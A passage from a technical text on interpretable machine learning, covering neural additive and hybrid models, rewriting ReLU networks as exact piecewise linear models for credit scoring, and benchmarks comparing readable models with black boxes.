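4. A one-layer network per feature also receives the unmixed embedding and produces that feature's curve.
5. The prediction is the sum of the curves and the transformer's score.

During training, the software randomly switches off whole terms of this sum, including the transformer's score. Each curve therefore has to capture its feature's effect itself, because the transformer's score is sometimes missing. When only one curve is left on, its best prediction is the average outcome at each value of its feature, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_k]$.

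Thielmann and colleagues derive a bound on the distance between the curve and this average. The bound relies on the cases where only one curve is on, and its simplest form assumes that the training error is spread evenly over the patterns of dropped terms. With nine features and a 10% chance of dropping each term independently, a given curve is the only term left on about once in a billion steps. The bound is therefore weak in practice, and the simulations are better evidence.

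In these simulations, the outcome was a sum of single-feature effects plus the product of all the features. The table gives the R-squared between the fitted and true curves, averaged over the features.

| Number of features | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Neural additive model | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| NAMformer with ramps | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
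| NAMformer with steps | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

NAMformer recovered the curves much better than the EBM once there were several features, though the EBM ran on its default settings. The averages hide some failures. With nine features and the ramp encoding, the standard deviation across the curves was 0.56, so at least one curve was badly wrong.

When features are correlated, the average outcome $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_k]$ also differs from the effect that an additive model estimates. In the earlier backfitting example with six flats, a balcony by itself adds 200 euros to the rent, but a curve that matched NAMformer's target would show 333 euros. The larger figure is useful for guessing a flat's rent from the balcony alone, but it overstates how much adding a balcony would raise the rent.

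Adding the curves did not make the transformer consistently worse on eight real datasets. NAMformer had a lower error than an EBM with pairs on nine of eleven regression datasets, including one where its error was 0.108 and the EBM's was 0.409. On four classification datasets, the two models' AUCs differed by at most 0.003. For problems like these four, the EBM is the better choice because a reader can inspect the whole model.

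### Sending each case to one model or the other

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, send each case either to a readable model or to a black box instead of adding the two together. In their linear version, a score above an upper threshold gives a "yes", a score below a lower threshold gives a "no", and the black box decides the cases in between. Another version uses short if-then rules, and the black box handles every case that no rule covers.

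Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of cases that the readable model decides. To train the rule version, they minimise

$$\text{error} + \alpha_1 \cdot \text{number of conditions in the rules} - \alpha_2 \cdot \text{transparency}$$

Raising $\alpha_2$ sends more cases to the rules, and raising $\alpha_1$ keeps the rules short. The method needs only the black box's predictions, so a company could use it with a model it cannot inspect.

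PiLiD gives a partial explanation of every prediction, whereas routing gives a complete explanation of some predictions and none of the others. The complete explanations are exact because the black box plays no part in those predictions. But the linear version of routing sends cases with middling scores to the black box, and these are often the applicants who most want to know why they were rejected.

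Routing also has its own form of non-identifiability. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) gives examples of hybrids that make the same predictions everywhere but divide the cases differently. This is less harmful than in PiLiD, because the explanation of a readable case is accurate however the cases are divided. But it makes the share of readable cases hard to control. Ferry and colleagues found that the random search in earlier methods prevented users from reliably reaching a chosen level of transparency. Their method searches for the best list of rules with a guaranteed minimum transparency. They report that it can match or sometimes beat a black box while being partly transparent.

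### How much the readable part carries

For a hybrid that adds its parts, the share of cases is no use as a measure, because the network contributes to all of them. The builder should instead report the share of the score's variance that the readable part carries:

$$\text{readable share} = \frac{\text{variance of the readable part's score}}{\text{variance of the total score}}$$

In hybrid A, the readable scores for the four applicants are −3, −1, +1 and +3, with a variance of 5. The total scores are −2, −2, 0 and +4, with a variance of 6. The readable part therefore accounts for 5/6, or 83%, of the variance in the total scores, and the network accounts for the other 17%.

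The figure makes sense only after orthogonalisation. In hybrid B, the same formula gives 33% for the curves and 167% for the network, because the two parts partly cancel. Shares that don't add up to about 100% indicate that the parts overlap. The figure is also an average, and individual cases can differ from it. In hybrid A, an applicant with missed payments and low debt has a readable score of +1, and the network cancels all of it. Each explanation should therefore show the network's contribution on its own line, beside the feature contributions.

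Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, calculated this share for eight credit datasets, using a hybrid of logistic regression and an orthogonalised network. They also measured the share of applicants whose decision would change if the lender used the readable part alone. Their third measure, the sign error, is how often the full model's predicted risk falls when a feature's value moves in the direction that its coefficient associates with higher risk. The table gives four of the datasets, with the sign error for the worst feature.

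| Dataset | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, plain network | AUC, hybrid | Readable share | Changed decisions | Worst sign error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Loan | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 98% | 0.5% | 5% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Taiwan | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% | 8.4% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% | 3.4% | 22% |

The hybrid gained the most accuracy on the datasets where its readable part explained the least of its predictions. On the Thomas data, the coefficients explain nearly all of the predictions, but logistic regression alone would have done almost as well. On the Taiwan data, the hybrid ranks borrowers much better than logistic regression, but one coefficient has the wrong sign for almost half of them. A claim that a hybrid is as accurate as a network and as readable as a regression should therefore include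 how much of the predictions the readable part explains on the same dataset.

The share of changed decisions can mislead when defaults are rare. Medina-Olivares and colleagues count a decision as changed when the predicted probability of default crosses 50%. Only 4% of the UK borrowers defaulted, so probably almost nobody came near that threshold under either version. A lender should calculate the share at the cutoff it uses.

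A low readable share can come from curved effects of single features as well as from interactions. The readable part in these tests was a set of straight lines, so the network also had to learn any curvature in a single feature's effect. Replacing the lines with splines or PiLiD's segments, and orthogonalising against those, would let the plots show that curvature. If the share is still low after that, the interactions matter, and the curves alone don't adequately explain the model.

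## Rewriting a ReLU network as a set of linear models

The deep network is the uninterpretable part of a hybrid model. If it uses ReLU units, however, it is a piecewise linear function, and anyone who has its weights can write out the linear pieces exactly, without changing the network or fitting a second model to its outputs.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

An input's activation pattern lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. For inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or by 0, so the whole network reduces to multiplication and addition.

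Take a network with two hidden layers. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights into each layer, $b_1$ and $b_2$ hold the constants, and $w_3$ and $b_3$ turn the second layer's output into the score $\eta$. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

$$h_1 = D_1(W_1x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = D_2(W_2h_1 + b_2), \qquad \eta = w_3h_2 + b_3$$

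Substituting each equation into the next gives

$$\eta = \underbrace{w_3D_2W_2D_1W_1}_{\text{coefficients}}\,x \;+\; \underbrace{w_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + w_3D_2b_2 + b_3}_{\text{intercept}}$$

This is a linear model, with one coefficient per feature and an intercept. Each additional layer adds a pair of matrices to the product. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\eta$ is the log-odds.

In this small example with invented weights, the features are an applicant's missed payments, $x_1$, and debt in tens of thousands of euros, $x_2$. The first layer computes $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Each hidden unit outputs $a_i = \max(0, z_i)$. The second layer computes $z_3 = a_1 + a_2 - 2$ and $z_4 = a_1 - 2a_2$. The log-odds of default are $a_3 + a_4 - 4$.

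| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debt | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| $z_1$, $z_2$ | 3, 2 | 3, −2 |
| $z_3$, $z_4$ | 3, −1 | 1, 3 |
| Activation pattern | on, on, on, off | on, off, on, on |
| Score | −1 | 0 |

For applicant A, only the last unit is off, so the coefficients are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

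The intercept is −7, so the network computes $2x_1 - 7$ for everyone with A's pattern. For applicant B, the second unit of the first layer is the one that outputs zero, and the same multiplication gives $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 8$. Debt has no effect on the score near A, but near B each additional 10,000 euros of debt adds 2 to the log-odds.

The pattern also determines where each formula applies. Every unit contributes one linear inequality, and for A's pattern the four inequalities are $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 > 1.5$ and $3x_2 < x_1 + 1$. Together they define a linear region that is a convex polytope, meaning it has flat sides and no dents. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that every linear region is a convex polytope.

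Two activation patterns can produce the same formula. For example, if every unit in some layer is off, the score is constant whatever the other units do. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, therefore distinguish activation regions from linear regions. But they prove that the two counts are very similar for almost all weights.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the coefficients for a case equal the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs. Any deep learning library can compute that gradient, so explaining a single case needs no special software. The intercept is the score minus the sum of each coefficient times its feature's value.

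#### Reading the formula correctly

The intercept changes from region to region, so it belongs in the explanation. *SpecXAI* (Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network to reproduce pictures of squares and found that the intercepts produced most of each picture, while the part that depended on the coefficients only corrected the edges.

Exact coefficients can also differ from those of a post-hoc approximation. Druc and colleagues compared exact coefficients with those from LIME, which fits a linear model to a black box's outputs on altered copies of an input. On two image classifiers, LIME gave much more weight to the background than the exact linear map did, although the networks were linear around each input. Druc and colleagues suggest that the altered copies may have been too unlike real images.

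*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) shows that a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and a baseline value. This holds if every mixture of the applicant's values and the baseline values falls in the applicant's own region. Applicants A and B are in different regions, so the formula fails if one is the baseline for the other. The formula will rarely apply in a network with many small regions.

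### Unwrapping a trained network

A network can have far more regions than anyone could list. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore list only the ones that contain training data:

1. Pass every training case through the trained network and record its activation pattern.
2. Group the cases that have the same pattern.
3. Compute the coefficients and intercept for each group.

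They tested this on four networks, each trained on 80% of a dataset. The first two datasets are simulated. One is a wave whose frequency changes, and the other is a pair of concentric rings of points. The last column below shows the average number of training cases per region.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | Regions with data | Training cases per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 160 | 64 | 25 |
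| Rings | 2 | 160 | 530 | 3.0 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | 155 | 2.6 |
| FICO credit applications | 35 | 160 | 7,423 | 1.06 |

The credit network has 7,423 linear models for about 7,900 training cases, or nearly one per applicant. Of its regions, 98.2% contained either a single case or only cases with the same outcome. The share was 84.9% on the rings dataset and 52.9% on the house price dataset.

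When a region contains only one case, its formula is still exactly what the network computes there, but the data can't show whether the coefficients are right. The 35 slopes describe how the score would change for applicants slightly different from that one, and the data has no such applicants in the region. With about one case per region, most new applicants probably fall into regions that are not on the list. The software can compute a formula for each of them, but nobody will have reviewed it in advance.

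#### Profiles and diagnostics

Sudjianto and colleagues show one feature's effect in a plot they call a local linear profile. It has a line segment for each of the largest regions, with the feature's coefficient as the slope. If the network has only one feature, the segments follow the network's curve. With more features, many regions cover the same range of the plotted feature, so the segments overlap and cross. The profile then shows that the slope varies, but not which other features cause the variation.

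They rank features by squaring each coefficient, multiplying it by the number of training cases in the region, and adding up the results. This ranking depends on the units, so the features need a common scale before they can be compared. If the debt in the example were in thousands of euros instead of tens of thousands, its coefficients would be a tenth as large and its importance a hundredth as large.

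Another plot shows each region as a line through its coefficients for all the features. If a feature's coefficients are all positive, Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that its effect is always increasing. However, the plot leaves out regions with only one case or only one outcome, so for the credit network it can show at most about 130 of the 7,423 regions. The feature could still have a decreasing effect in the others.

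The most informative diagnostic is to test each region's linear model on all the training data as well as on its own cases. In the rings data, the model for the largest region has an AUC of 0.74 on its own 62 cases and 0.50 on the whole dataset, which is no better than guessing. This would be expected if each linear model approximates a different part of a circle. In the credit data, several of the largest regions' models did poorly on their own cases but well on the whole dataset. Their coefficients were similar, so thousands of regions were repeating roughly the same linear model.

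### Merging and flattening

If neighbouring regions have similar formulas, the builder can replace them with one. Sudjianto and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Compute the centre of each region, which is the average of its training cases.
2. Link each region to its nearest neighbours.
3. Merge regions with similar coefficients and intercepts, but only along these links, until a chosen number of groups remains.
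4. Add any group with fewer than about 30 cases to the nearest large one.
5. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the data in each group.

The fifth step fits new coefficients to the data instead of taking them from the network's weights. The result is a different model that uses the network only to assign cases to groups and no longer reproduces its predictions exactly. The original pieces always meet at their boundaries, but separately fitted regressions may not, so the prediction can jump between groups.

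Flattening then builds a new network with one hidden layer, which has one ReLU unit for each merged group. The groups' coefficients serve as the starting weights, and training then adjusts them. Several units can be on at once, so a prediction may again combine several linear models.

The table gives test results averaged over 100 repetitions. The last row of results is for a network the same size as the flattened one but with random starting weights.

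| Model | Wave (MSE) | Rings (AUC) | House prices (MSE) | Credit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.049 | 0.917 | 0.0074 | 0.800 |
| Merged | 0.072 | 0.872 | 0.0079 | 0.805 |
| Flattened | 0.084 | 0.885 | 0.0087 | 0.796 |
| Small network, random start | 0.335 | 0.828 | 0.0132 | 0.755 |
| Average number of groups | 10.3 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

On the credit data, merging usually left one or two linear models, which predicted as well as the network. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that the network was overcomplicated for this dataset and that logistic regression is enough. This finding is useful because it gives a reason to discard the network, but it doesn't show that the network was readable. They also describe the merged models' performance on the other three datasets as close to the original network's. That is fair for the house prices, where merging made predictions only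 slightly worse, but generous for the simulated data, where merging lowered AUC by 0.045 on the rings and raised the error by almost 50% on the wave.

They also compute p-values for the coefficients within each merged group. As with p-values for selected interactions, these are probably too small, because the same data determined the groups.

#### The home-lending case

The most favourable example comes from mortgage lending. Sudjianto and one co-author, Rahul Singh, worked at the bank Wells Fargo. According to the paper, regulated lenders must be able to check whether a model's effects make business sense. Their data covered a million loans with 55 predictors, and they drew a sample from it in which half the loans had defaulted. The network had only two hidden layers of five units each.

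Unwrapping gave 62 regions, 14 of which contained a single case or a single outcome. Merging reduced them to three groups:

| Group | Share of the sample | Default rate in the sample | Most important factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 85% | 46% | Credit score, loan relative to house value |
| Low credit quality | 11% | 90% | Whether the borrower is behind on payments |
| High credit quality | 3% | 15% | Whether the loan dates from before the financial crisis |

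The paper's comparison table lists a test AUC of 0.832 for the network and 0.839 for the merged model. But the text gives the network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would make the merged model slightly worse. The difference is small either way, and the merged model's three regressions are far easier to check than the network.

The lender still needs the original network to decide which regression applies, because the software looks up an applicant's group from their activation pattern. The coefficients explain the score within a group, but not why an applicant belongs to the low-quality group. In this example, the groups mostly follow credit score and loan-to-value ratio, so the lender could probably replace the lookup with simple cutoffs on those two features.

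### How many regions a network has

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit divides the input space with one flat boundary. With a single feature, the boundaries are points, and $m$ points cut a line into $m + 1$ pieces. In general, $m$ boundaries in random positions divide a space of $n$ features into this many regions:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

For a layer of 40 units, the formula gives:

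| Features | 1 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 41 | 821 | 760,099 | about 1.1 trillion |

The count depends strongly on the number of features. With 40 or more features, it reaches its maximum of $2^{40}$, because every combination of on and off is then possible.

In deeper networks, the boundary of a later unit can bend wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, so it can cross the same straight line many times. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) cites a construction by Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth from $3n + 4$ units. With 34 units, this construction produces 1,024 teeth, while a single layer of 34 units can produce at most 35 linear pieces. But a network whose weights are all zero has one region, however many units it has.

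Real networks have far fewer linear regions for their size than the sawtooth network. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights of that network, most of its teeth disappeared. They also proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line started close to the number of units and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training.

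Hanin and Rolnick's other 2019 paper extends the result to whole regions of the input space. For a network with $N$ units and $n$ features, the average number of regions is about $N^n/n!$ when $N$ is much larger than $n$, whatever the depth. A network with three layers of 32 units and two features should therefore have about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions. They trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task where having many regions helps. The number of regions rose somewhat, but never by more than a small factor.

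This result is reassuring only when there are few features. For the 160-unit networks that Sudjianto and colleagues unwrapped, the formula for a single layer gives 161 regions with one feature, of which 64 contained training data, and about 12,900 with two, of which 530 did. With the 35 features of the credit data, it gives more than $10^{35}$, so it isn't surprising that two applicants rarely shared a region. Adding training data wouldn't help much, because most new cases would fall in new regions.

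### Training for fewer regions

Merging simplifies the list after training, but the builder can also train the network to have fewer regions. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) counts the regions of networks that approximate three standard test functions of two inputs. It compares networks trained with and without an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many weights towards zero. For one of the functions, it also tests dropout.

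| Training method | Regions relative to the same network without it |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty of 0.001 | 0.28 |
| L1 penalty of 0.0001 | 0.46 |
| L1 penalty of 0.00001 | 0.82 |
| L1 penalty of 0.000001 | 1.09 |
| Dropout of 10% | 4.1 |
| Dropout of 20% | 3.5 |

A strong L1 penalty removed almost three quarters of the regions but reduced accuracy, especially on the function with the most bumps. Moderate penalties sometimes improved accuracy on test data. Dropout increased the number of regions, probably because the network needs redundant units to cope with losing some of them. An L1 penalty is therefore a better way than dropout to control overfitting in a network that will be unwrapped. However, these functions have only two inputs, and cutting $10^{35}$ possible regions by three quarters would still leave nearly every applicant in a region with no other applicants.

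Longer training and weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, may also help. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely region boundaries are packed near the data. When they trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the density fell late in training, long after the network had started to fit the images. Networks trained with more weight decay generally had a lower density. The late drop also coincided with better resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an error. Patel and Montúfar cite earlier work by Croce and colleagues, who enlarged the regions to improve this resistance.

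The simplest way to get fewer regions is to use fewer units and features. The home-lending network had ten hidden units, so it could have at most 1,024 activation patterns.

### Convolutional, graph and recurrent networks

The derivation requires only that everything between the ReLUs is linear. A convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at each position in an image, meets this condition because it is multiplication by one large matrix with many repeated entries. Villani and McBurney extend the formula to graph networks, in which each node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Once all the nodes' values are in one long vector, this step is also a matrix multiplication. Plain recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly along a sequence, are a special case.

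The result fails when a network multiplies the outputs of two units. Suppose one unit computes $x_1 + 1$, another computes $x_2 + 2$, and both are on. Their product is $x_1x_2 + 2x_1 + x_2 + 2$. The $x_1x_2$ term is an interaction, so $x_1$ has no fixed coefficient even within one region. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common kind of recurrent network, contain such products. Villani and McBurney can still write out the function for each pattern, but it is a polynomial instead of a linear model. Language models also contain such products, so a local linear map of one needs additional steps.

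### Explaining one path at a time

Lim and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to a small network. A region's linear model adds up the influence of every active unit, and influences with opposite signs can cancel. In their example, the score is $h_1 - h_2 + 1$ when all the units are active, where $h_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 4$. This simplifies to $5 - 2x_1$. The input $x_2$ drops out because it raises the score through the first unit and lowers it by the same amount through the second.

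Their method, pathwise explanation, starts from the output and keeps only the few units in each layer that contribute most to the chosen class. It then computes the linear model for the connections among those units. For the point (1, 4), it keeps $h_1$ and drops $h_2$, so the explanation is that $x_2$ supports a positive prediction and $x_1$ opposes it.

This shows where the support for a prediction comes from, but it shouldn't replace the full formula. Changing $x_2$ slightly at that point does not change the score, so an applicant who acted on the path's coefficient would see no improvement. Unwrapping gives $x_2$ a coefficient of zero, which correctly describes how such a change affects the prediction. Both coefficients could be shown when large effects cancel.

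Lim and colleagues tested paths on an image classifier with ten classes. They revealed the pixels of each image in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's performance rose, with higher scores being better. Paths scored 0.936, compared with 0.822 for the full coefficients and 0.883 for coefficients multiplied by pixel values. When they removed the pixels instead, lower scores were better, and paths scored 0.179, compared with 0.255 for the full coefficients and 0.215 for the multiplied ones. Two other gradient-based methods did slightly better than paths on removal. Separate paths could also pick out different parts of one image, such as a fox's eyes and its ears. Users choose how many units to keep per layer and how many layers to cover, so the same prediction has many possible path explanations.

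### Does an exact list make a network readable?

Sudjianto and colleagues say that unwrapping makes ReLU networks intrinsically interpretable, because the linear models reproduce the network exactly. Villani and McBurney prove that every ReLU network equals a decision tree that splits on weighted sums of features and has a linear model at each leaf. They call such trees white-box models and argue that computing the tree lets people fully comprehend the network's behaviour, but they acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

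Because the rewriting is exact, an explanation based on it can't rely on a feature that the model doesn't use. But the list of linear models is long. The credit network has 6,401 weights and constants, while its 7,423 linear models have 36 numbers each, or 267,228 in total. The rewritten version is therefore about 42 times as long as the network, and it covers only the regions with training data. Lipton's point that a large decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network applies almost directly here, and unwrapping leaves the credit network as much of a black box as it was before.

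The home-lending network, by contrast, has 316 weights and constants, while its 62 linear models have 3,472 numbers in total and the three merged regressions have 168. Merging made the model readable but replaced the network's own formulas. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) compares single regions of a network to atoms and groups of regions to molecules, an analogy that fits this case.

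Exact coefficients can also change abruptly. In the example network, consider two applicants with two missed payments each, one with 10,100 euros of debt and the other with 9,900 euros. Their scores are almost the same, at −2.97 and −3.00, but the formula is $x_1 + 3x_2 - 8$ for the first and $2x_1 - 7$ for the second. The first applicant would learn that debt matters more than missed payments, and the second that debt doesn't matter.

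Such cases are common in large networks. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ for a network with $N$ units, so doubling the number of units roughly halves the distance. Crossing a boundary doesn't always change the formula this much, since neighbouring regions often have similar coefficients, as in the credit data. But an applicant can't tell from the list alone whether their formula would still hold after a realistic change in their circumstances.

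### Where unwrapping helps

The builder can check how far each formula extends. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary is the smallest value, over all the units, of

$$\frac{|z_i(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_i(x) \rVert}$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's input before the ReLU and the denominator is the length of its gradient. For applicant A, the smallest value is 0.32 and belongs to $z_4$. If only the debt changes, the formula holds until it reaches 13,300 euros, after which each additional 10,000 euros adds 3 to the log-odds. An explanation that "debt has no effect on your score" should therefore include that limit. When the limit is too close to cover any change the applicant might make, recomputing the score at the new values is more useful than giving a coefficient.

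Unwrapping can also help show whether a network is unnecessarily complex. If most regions contain only one case, the coefficients need outside evidence before anyone relies on them. If the largest regions' models predict well across the whole dataset, as in the credit example, a plain regression may work as well as the network. If merging leaves a few groups with clear meanings, the builder can try to define them by simple cutoffs, fit a regression in each, and drop the network.

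Reading the full list of linear models is a worthwhile way to understand a network only if it has few features and perhaps a few dozen regions. For a larger network, the list still gives the exact local effect of each feature for a single case, which is the same information as the gradient. Two networks that predict equally well can also have different lists, because the regions depend on the solution that training reached. Before drawing conclusions about the data from the coefficients, the builder should retrain the network several times and check that the main effects keep their signs.

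## Measuring how much accuracy the restriction costs

A readable model gives up some flexibility, so a builder needs to know how much worse its predictions become. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models are not generally less accurate than black boxes, even on a fixed dataset with a fixed metric. Rudin argues in a 2018 paper that, for tabular data with meaningful features, simple classifiers often do about as well after preprocessing as boosted trees or deep networks.

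In theory, the best additive model can't have lower error than the best neural network, because a large enough network can approximate any additive model. It can have higher error, since no additive model can reproduce some functions, such as XOR. Seet and colleagues therefore expect additive models to do worse on data dominated by interactions among many features, though they add that these models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets.

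### The best attainable fit and the fit from limited data

Both arguments can be right, because the mathematical one concerns the best fit a class of models could reach with unlimited data. In practice, data is limited and noisy, and a more flexible model has more to estimate from it.

Suppose an outcome depends on two yes-or-no features, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature has its own effect, and a small interaction adds 0.1 when the features match and subtracts 0.1 when they differ. The rest is random noise with a variance of 1. An additive model can't represent the interaction, so its mean squared error is always at least 0.1² = 0.01 above the lowest possible. But it has only three coefficients, while a model with the interaction has four. With $n$ rows spread evenly over the combinations, each coefficient fitted by least squares adds $1/n$ to the expected error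 on new cases.

| Rows | Additive model | Model with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.085 | 1.100 |
| 100 | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| 400 | 1.018 | 1.010 |
| Unlimited | 1.010 | 1.000 |

With fewer than 100 rows, the additive model predicts better even though its form is wrong. The effect grows with the number of features. By the same rule, estimating all 435 pairwise interactions among 30 features from 1,000 rows would add about 0.44 to the error, so leaving them out is better unless together they explain more than that. In practice, black-box models use penalties, early stopping and averaging to limit this added error, so they lose less accuracy on small datasets than calculated here.

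### The Rashomon-set argument

Rudin's 2018 paper also gives a general reason to expect that an accurate, simple model exists. Finite, noisy data rarely determine a single best model, so the Rashomon set, all the models that predict almost as well as the best one, is often large. A large set is likely to contain many kinds of models, at least one of which may be readable.

In the two-feature example, whether the additive model belongs to the set depends on the noise. Suppose "almost as well" means an error within 2% of the best. With unlimited data, the additive model's error is 1.01 and the best is 1.00, so the additive model belongs to the set. If the noise had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, omitting the same interaction would double the error from 0.01 to 0.02, putting the additive model far outside the set. The argument is therefore more convincing for outcomes that the available features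 predict poorly, such as reoffending or loan default, than for outcomes they almost determine, such as measurements of a physical process.

Even a very large set may contain no readable model, since it could consist of millions of deep networks that differ only in their weights. Or it may contain a simple model of a kind the builder doesn't try, such as a short list of rules. A simple, accurate model is more likely to exist when very different algorithms score about the same on a dataset. If a boosted-tree model beats everything else by a wide margin, an equally accurate additive model is less likely.

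Correcting an error in a model can lower its score on a fixed test set. A test set taken from the same pneumonia records would also contain well-treated asthmatic patients, so correcting the misleading asthma curve would probably reduce the measured accuracy. Benchmark scores therefore don't include the benefit of finding such an error.

### Additive models against the black boxes of their time

In *GAM(e) changer or not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five kinds of additive model with six other models on 12 datasets, using default or recommended settings. On the seven classification tasks, the largest gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box was 0.012 in F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags.

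The EBM was the best interpretable model on all five regression tasks and the best model overall on two. Zschech and colleagues describe the scores as very close where a black box won. That is too generous for bike rentals, where the EBM's root mean squared error was 46% higher than XGBoost's (0.060 versus 0.041) and its mean squared error was more than twice as high. The absolute difference of 0.019 looks small only because of the units.

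*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, tuned the models properly. It compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, using a large cross-validated search over settings, for a total of 68,500 model runs. Half the datasets were for regression and half for binary classification, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026). Two of the alternatives, linear or logistic regression and decision trees, were also interpretable. The other five were black boxes, namely random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks.

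Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This means that an interpretable model is not necessarily less accurate, though it can still be less accurate on some datasets, such as bike rentals. Their comparison was more demanding than PiLiD's in 2020, which left out boosted trees, but it predates the strongest current black-box models.

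#### How much the stricter forms lose

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger benchmark, with 137 regression and 79 binary classification datasets. They tested nine readable methods for regression and seven for classification, but no black boxes. Their results therefore show how much accuracy a builder loses by choosing a stricter form than an EBM, but not how much is lost by choosing a readable model over a black box.

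In regression, the loss of accuracy is clear. The EBM ranked first, followed by a group made up of IGANN, polynomial regression with a penalty, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods came last. But Billa and colleagues found no significant difference between the EBM and symbolic regression when they compared R-squared values instead of ranks, so someone who needs a formula short enough to write down may lose little accuracy by using symbolic regression.

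In classification, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do better from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how close to linear the relationship is. This worked for most pairs of methods in regression but almost never in classification, so the builder of a classifier has to test the candidates on the data.

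### Using every pair of features

Dimitriadis and colleagues test a new additive model, CoGA2M, on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets with published results for about 30 other models. CoGA2M builds each feature's curve from a straight line and splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots. For every pair of features, it multiplies their splines to form a surface. Penalties shrink the unneeded parts.

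It ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multiclass classification. Dimitriadis and colleagues place it in the top third throughout, which is correct for classification but slightly overstates its regression rank. They did not tune it, while the published results for the other models came from extensive tuning, so tuning might improve its rank.

These ranks are good evidence that, for many tabular datasets, main effects and pairs are enough and interactions among three or more features often add little. They are weaker evidence that readable models perform well. With 30 features, CoGA2M has 30 curves and 435 heatmaps to read, and Dimitriadis and colleagues report that a version without pairs did worse in their trials. Some of CoGA2M's surfaces also have pronounced hills and valleys where there are no data.

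#### When new cases differ from the training data

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested whether the additive form helps when new cases come from a part of the feature space that the training data did not cover. In each of 48 regression datasets with only numerical features, they used a search algorithm to find a region inside the data that a simple model predicted badly after training on everything outside it. They used the cases in that region as the test set and measured how much R-squared fell, compared with an ordinary test set, for CoGA2M and for LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree package.

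The search produced usable test sets for 40 datasets, and the published comparison covers 22 of them. Across those 22, CoGA2M's R-squared fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average, and it fell less on 18 of them. Much of that average difference comes from two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, where LightGBM failed badly. Without them, the average difference would be 0.10.

The significance tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only an advantage for CoGA2M. The p-values were 0.023 from a t-test and 0.006 from resampling the datasets. A two-tailed t-test would give about 0.046.

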